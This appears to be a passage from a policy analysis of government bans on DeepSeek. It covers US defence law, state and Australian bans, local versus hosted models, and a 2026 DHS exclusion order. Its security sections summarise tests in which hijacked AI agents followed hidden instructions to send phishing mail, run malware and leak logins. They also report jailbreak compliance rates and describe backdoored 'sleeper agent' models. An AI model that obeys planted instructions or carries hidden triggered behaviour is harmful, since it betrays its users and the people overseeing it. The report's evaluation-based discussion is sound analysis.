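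Congress legislated on DeepSeek in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 6604 gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards that require the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems run by intelligence agencies or by contractors on their behalf (U.S. Congress, 2025). The standards must include exceptions for research and national security, with safeguards.

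The Pentagon's section of the same law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, is broader. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to remove from the department's systems "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek had developed, which includes the open weights as well as the app. The ban also covers AI from High-Flyer and from any company in which High-Flyer holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use any of this AI on Pentagon contracts. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing or mission-critical work.

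Neither section applied to ordinary civilian agencies. NASA and the Commerce Department had only their own internal rules until the Homeland Security order of July 2026.

### US states

Texas was the first state to act. Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps from state devices, citing data collection and the risk that the Chinese Communist Party would infiltrate critical infrastructure. In February, New York banned DeepSeek from devices that the state's IT office manages, citing foreign government surveillance.

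Virginia's order was more specific. Governor Glenn Youngkin wrote on 11 February that the app "contains code capable of transmitting user login information to China Mobile", and that it disabled encryption on certain Apple devices. Feroot had found the login code, but nobody had seen it send anything. The order covers state devices, state wireless networks and public universities, so a student at a public university may not use DeepSeek over the campus wifi, even on a private phone.

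Other states cited evidence of varying strength. Oregon's IT department cited the collection of "keystroke patterns and rhythms", a practice that DeepSeek later denied. The Florida Department of Financial Services (2025) cited Article 16 of China's National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence officials "read or collect relevant files, material or items". Article 16 arguably supports the case for a ban better than the more famous Article 7, because it covers officials obtaining material rather than a general duty to help them.

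There is no agreed count of the states that have banned DeepSeek on government devices. In January 2026 Christakis and Raj named ten: Texas, New York, Virginia, Oregon, Tennessee, Arkansas, Alabama, Kansas, Georgia and Nebraska. They did not present the list as complete, so ten is a minimum. The count also depends on whether it includes bans that apply to a single department, as in Montana and Florida.

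### What the bans leave open

The bans protect official information on government devices, but they do much less to stop an official from retyping a draft memo into DeepSeek on a private phone. Andrew Charlton, the Australian government's cybersecurity envoy, accepted that the app would remain available on private devices and argued that government systems were the main source of the risk.

A rule about information can close some of that gap. The South Australian Government (2025) told public servants not to use DeepSeek for any government work or enter government information into it. It also required agencies that let staff read official data on their own phones to assess the risk of having DeepSeek on those phones. Such rules are hard to enforce, since an agency cannot see what an employee types at home, but employees can no longer claim that the ban covered only devices.

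Early bans differed in how they covered contractors, who also hold government information. Queensland's policy covered contractors and vendors with access to government networks, data or devices, and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* took the same approach. The American defence law covers contractors only while they are working on a Pentagon contract, so a company can still use DeepSeek for its other clients. In early 2026, the US government designated Anthropic, an American AI company, a supply-chain risk, a step it had not taken against DeepSeek. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported that the designation in effect barred any company doing business with the Pentagon from using Anthropic's technology.

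Australia's exemption of critical infrastructure is the hardest gap to defend. Packham reported that officials gave operators "strong encouragement" to remove DeepSeek but chose not to compel them, although the government has the legal power to do so in electricity, communications, finance and transport. James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, said that an app too risky for government was "hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". Bassi could see why Beijing might value government communications more than a private citizen's chats, but not why that should exempt a power company. An engineer's prompt about a grid fault could be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as most civil servants' prompts. A government can include infrastructure operators from the start, as Taiwan did.

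### One company or every chatbot

Banning DeepSeek by name is practical because an IT department can block one company's app and website within hours, and staff can keep using other tools. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) states that Western Australia's restriction does not extend to other AI products. There is also a principled case for singling out DeepSeek, since an American chatbot may collect as much data but does not store it in China.

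The same reasoning applies to any Chinese chatbot with servers in China, but a ban that names only one leaves the others available until someone notices them. Alastair MacGibbon of the Australian security firm CyberCX warned against playing "whack-a-mole" and wanted restrictions on all technology with connections to China, including cars. That is too broad for a rule about office software, but legislators have tried narrower versions. Kansas banned DeepSeek and other AI platforms controlled by a "country of concern". In Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act would require officials to list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and restrict its use by federal agencies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). The Pentagon's section of the 2025 defence law also required the secretary to consider excluding AI from other companies based in adversary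 countries.

Some governments restricted chatbots regardless of origin. India's finance ministry told staff on 29 January 2025 to avoid AI tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc." on office devices, because they endangered confidential documents. A ban on DeepSeek alone would not stop officials from sending secret documents outside the government through ChatGPT. But under a broader restriction, staff who find chatbots useful may turn to their own phones, where their employer has no control.

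Murray (2025) reported in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* that the Department of Homeland Security had barred US Coast Guard members from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work, but that the Coast Guard let them use three government chatbots instead. Queensland likewise told employees to use only tools that their agencies had authorised, such as the state's own QChat.

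A list of approved tools seems the best permanent rule, because it blocks new products until they are approved. The Pentagon, by contrast, blocked DeepSeek's site only after discovering that its staff were using it. A ban on a named company still makes sense as an emergency measure, and some governments soon treated it as one. Queensland replaced its DeepSeek policy within the month with a general policy on restricted applications. According to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025), the Australian government ordered its agencies in October 2025 to remove everything on a central "Deny List", so that it could add products without writing a new direction for each.

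## Whether running the model locally removes the risk

Blocking DeepSeek's app and website does not settle what to do about its models, which anyone can download and run without DeepSeek's involvement. In 2025 the availability of these downloads became the main objection to the TikTok analogy, because the argument about Chinese access to data applies to the hosted service and not to downloaded models.

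In the week DeepSeek became famous, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American search company Perplexity, told users that Perplexity ran R1 in American and European data centres and that none of their data went to China. NowSecure's February advice to run the model locally also relied on the distinction between the model and DeepSeek's own service. By then, Microsoft and Amazon had added R1 to their clouds.

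The objection is correct about prompts. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. Only the software around the model can send anything, and an agency can test that software by disconnecting the machine from the internet and seeing whether the model still answers.

### One tender, four routes

Suppose an official in Adelaide wants a summary of a confidential tender for a new hospital. Who receives the document depends on how the official uses DeepSeek.

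| Route | Who receives the tender | Law that governs the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek in Hangzhou | Chinese law |
| Another company's product that calls DeepSeek's API | That company, then DeepSeek | The law of the company's home country, then Chinese law |
| A US cloud provider running the weights | The cloud provider | US law, plus Australian law for its business in Australia |
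| The agency's own server | Nobody outside the agency | Australian law |

A product that calls DeepSeek's API is the hardest case to notice, because it may be sold under another company's name with no mention of DeepSeek. Blocking DeepSeek's website on the office network does not help, because the vendor's server makes the connection. A tender entered into the product still ends up in Hangzhou, as it would through the app.

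If an Australian agency uses the American cloud provider, DeepSeek receives nothing, but a foreign company still holds the tender. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can make American providers hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The agency would be replacing possible Chinese access with possible American access. It may reasonably prefer that, since Australia and the United States are allies and an American provider can challenge a demand in court. A US agency would not have the foreign-access problem, because the provider is American.

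The agency's own server is the safest of the four, as long as the model runs there without outside connections. If the agency lets the model search the web or send email, the searches and emails can carry parts of the tender outside the agency.

### The memory problem

Few officials could run the full R1 on their office computers. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB of memory at one byte each, and processing the conversation takes additional memory. A typical office laptop has 16 or 32 GB. Even a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 80 GB each, has only 640 GB. A server with eight of the later H200 chips has enough memory, at 1,128 GB, but costs several hundred thousand dollars.

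R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each word fragment. This saves computation but not memory, because the next fragment may need different parameters. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the memory needed to about 336 GB, but would make the model somewhat less accurate.

The problem has grown since R1. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need about 1,600 GB at one byte per parameter, while the smaller has 284 billion and would need about 284 GB.

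People who say they run DeepSeek on a laptop are usually running a distilled version, which is a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 training examples, then trained six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. These models range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter version needs about 8 GB, but it is a Llama model trained to imitate R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5 per cent.

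Third-party hosting is therefore the practical choice for most organisations that want the full model. A large government can afford its own server, and the expense may be worth it for a ministry that handles secrets. But most members of the public who wanted DeepSeek in January 2025 downloaded the free app, so the published weights did little to reduce their risk.

### Censored answers

Running DeepSeek's model locally does not remove all of its censorship. TechCrunch (2025), in *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*, described a belief that the censorship existed only in the app. The app did have its own filter, which explains why users saw answers appear and then disappear. But when TechCrunch tried a copy of R1 on the servers of the American company Groq, the model answered a question about the Kent State shootings in Ohio and refused one about Tiananmen Square.

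Naseh and colleagues (2025) examined this in much more depth in *R1dacted*. They assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 refused but other models answered, all on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. They then varied the wording, context and language to see when R1 still refused, and tested whether the distilled models had inherited the refusals. They concluded that the censorship probably came from choices DeepSeek made in training the model.

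The figure of 10,030 shows that the censorship in the weights covers far more than a few famous subjects. It is not a refusal rate, because the researchers selected prompts that R1 would refuse. An analyst writing about Taiwan would encounter the censorship, but an official summarising a hospital tender may never do so.

Anyone with the weights can also try to train the censorship out, which users of the hosted service cannot do. Perplexity did so in February 2025 and published the result as R1 1776.

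### Security weaknesses

The best public evidence on security comes from *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results apply to local deployment.

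The most relevant test for an office was the one on hijacking agents, which are models that can act for a user, such as by reading email and running programs. An attacker tries to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

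CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training. When jailbroken, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. That is a serious problem for a model anyone can download, but it matters less to an agency whose staff use it to summarise tenders.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but the gaps it found are too large for that to explain. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones it tested, so the exact ratios are of little use for judging V4.

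In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found serious vulnerabilities in about 19 per cent of R1's responses to coding requests. The share rose to about 27 per cent when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended the increase, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

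### Why nobody can read the weights

CrowdStrike found the pattern only by running the model many times. A reviewer can read the source code of ordinary software and look for an instruction that sends a file abroad or changes the program's behaviour on a certain date. R1's weights contain no such instructions, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could check. Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but they cannot produce a complete list of what it will do.

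Testing has limits too, because nobody can try every possible prompt. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek planted such behaviour, but the company has not published its training data or full training code, so outsiders cannot check what went into the model.

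Conventional malware is a smaller worry. DeepSeek distributes its weights in a format called safetensors, which stores numbers without executable code, and programmers can read the short programs that come with the weights.

These are all reasons for caution about the model, but they are not what the TikTok analogy is about. R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square does not give the Chinese state access to prompts. If an attacker hijacks a local agent, data may leak to the attacker, who could be a criminal in any country. A government can deal with such faults by testing every model it uses, wherever the developer is based. Only the suspicion of deliberate tampering depends on the developer's nationality, and there is less evidence for it than there is that the hosted service stores prompts in China.

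### The Australian exclusion

South Australia and Victoria wrote the distinction between the service and the model into their bans. The South Australian Government defines DeepSeek's products as anything that the company or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly". It then leaves out open-source language models that meet three conditions:

- "the entire codebase is available for inspection";
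- the agency runs the model locally on a government system;
- appropriate mitigations are in place.

The Victorian Government uses the same words. Both states were following Stephanie Foster's federal direction of 4 February 2025, so the shared wording probably came from the federal government. But neither state attributes the exclusion to Foster, and it would be unsafe to assume from a state's definition that a federal department may run R1.

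In the Adelaide example, the ban clearly covers the app and the product that calls DeepSeek's API, but the exclusion could allow the model on the agency's own server. It is doubtful whether the exclusion extends to the American cloud. An agency might argue that space it rents there is a government system, but a chatbot that the cloud company runs for many customers is unlikely to qualify.

The condition about the codebase is the weakest part of the rule. A strict reading might rule out DeepSeek's models altogether, since the company has not released all of its training code. Under a looser reading, the programs that load and run the weights satisfy the condition, but inspecting them would not reveal censorship or a hidden behaviour. A requirement to test the model would have been more useful. Neither government specifies what counts as an appropriate mitigation.

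Victoria is much more specific about the hosted service. An agency with an approved reason to use it must install it on a separate government device with no access to official information. Staff may enter only public information and must log in with a generic or specially approved email address. These precautions all limit what DeepSeek can learn. A local model could work on the tender itself, because it sends no data to DeepSeek.

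### The US order of July 2026

The US Department of Homeland Security took a broader approach. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 to federal civilian agencies (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order is dated 24 July 2026, although *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The department published the order in the Federal Register on 20 October.

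Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), that law created a council to decide whether suppliers or products endanger national security. The council reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. Homeland Security can then exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can do so for defence and intelligence agencies.

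Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately and strike their products from approved lists and online purchasing sites. They also had to remove any products they already had or request an exception. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors and subcontractors serving the agencies must comply too, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026).

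Most of Mullin's reasons repeat the TikTok analogy. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has broad authority to access private companies' infrastructure. Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data there, which "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". Mullin also objected that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices. The order, as quoted by Woollacott, limits this objection to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", so whoever drafted it evidently knew that other instances existed.

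Only one of the published reasons clearly applies to those other instances. Mullin wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order then cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and Bot Mutiny lists NowSecure's analysis in its footnotes. NowSecure's findings are good evidence about the app but no evidence about the weights. CAISI's hijacking tests would have supported the claim about vulnerabilities much better. The council may have had stronger evidence that the government has not published.

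An agency could request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and could propose other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides each request. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Mullin also encouraged agencies to watch their network traffic for unusual activity until they had removed DeepSeek.

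The order does not apply to national security systems, which Congress dealt with in its December 2025 defence law. It also leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

### Whether the order covers downloaded weights

Mullin did not settle this explicitly. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written article, found that the text never uses the word "weights" or defines "implementations". Congress had been clearer in the defence law, which covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed.

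The safer reading of the order is that an agency running R1 on its own server must remove the weights or obtain an exception. The agency could argue that the order is about procurement and that nobody buys a free download, but that argument is weak. The command to remove DeepSeek's products is separate from the command to stop buying them, and a model that DeepSeek built and published is naturally one of its products. The sentence about malware in the models would also make little sense if the order covered only the app.

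The order probably also covers a copy of R1 on an American cloud, as a third-party service, and R1 1776, even though Perplexity retrained that model to remove the censorship and running it sends nothing to China. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, as Johnson notes. An agency could therefore run Alibaba's original Qwen model without breaching the order, but not the version DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

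It is less clear how far the order extends. Woollacott takes it to cover any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. That would include an accounting program whose developer once used R1 to write some of the code, although the program contains no part of R1 and never contacts DeepSeek. Few vendors could prove that none of their programmers had done so. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. A narrower rule, covering products that contain DeepSeek's weights or send data to its API, would be easier to enforce and would still cover a vendor that sends a tender to DeepSeek without disclosing it.

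China objected to the whole order. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 20 October that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The objection is unconvincing when applied to the hosted service, since few governments would want their officials' prompts stored in a rival's jurisdiction. It is stronger against a ban on copies that run entirely on American servers, because Mullin's published case for banning those consists of one sentence about malware and a study of a phone app.
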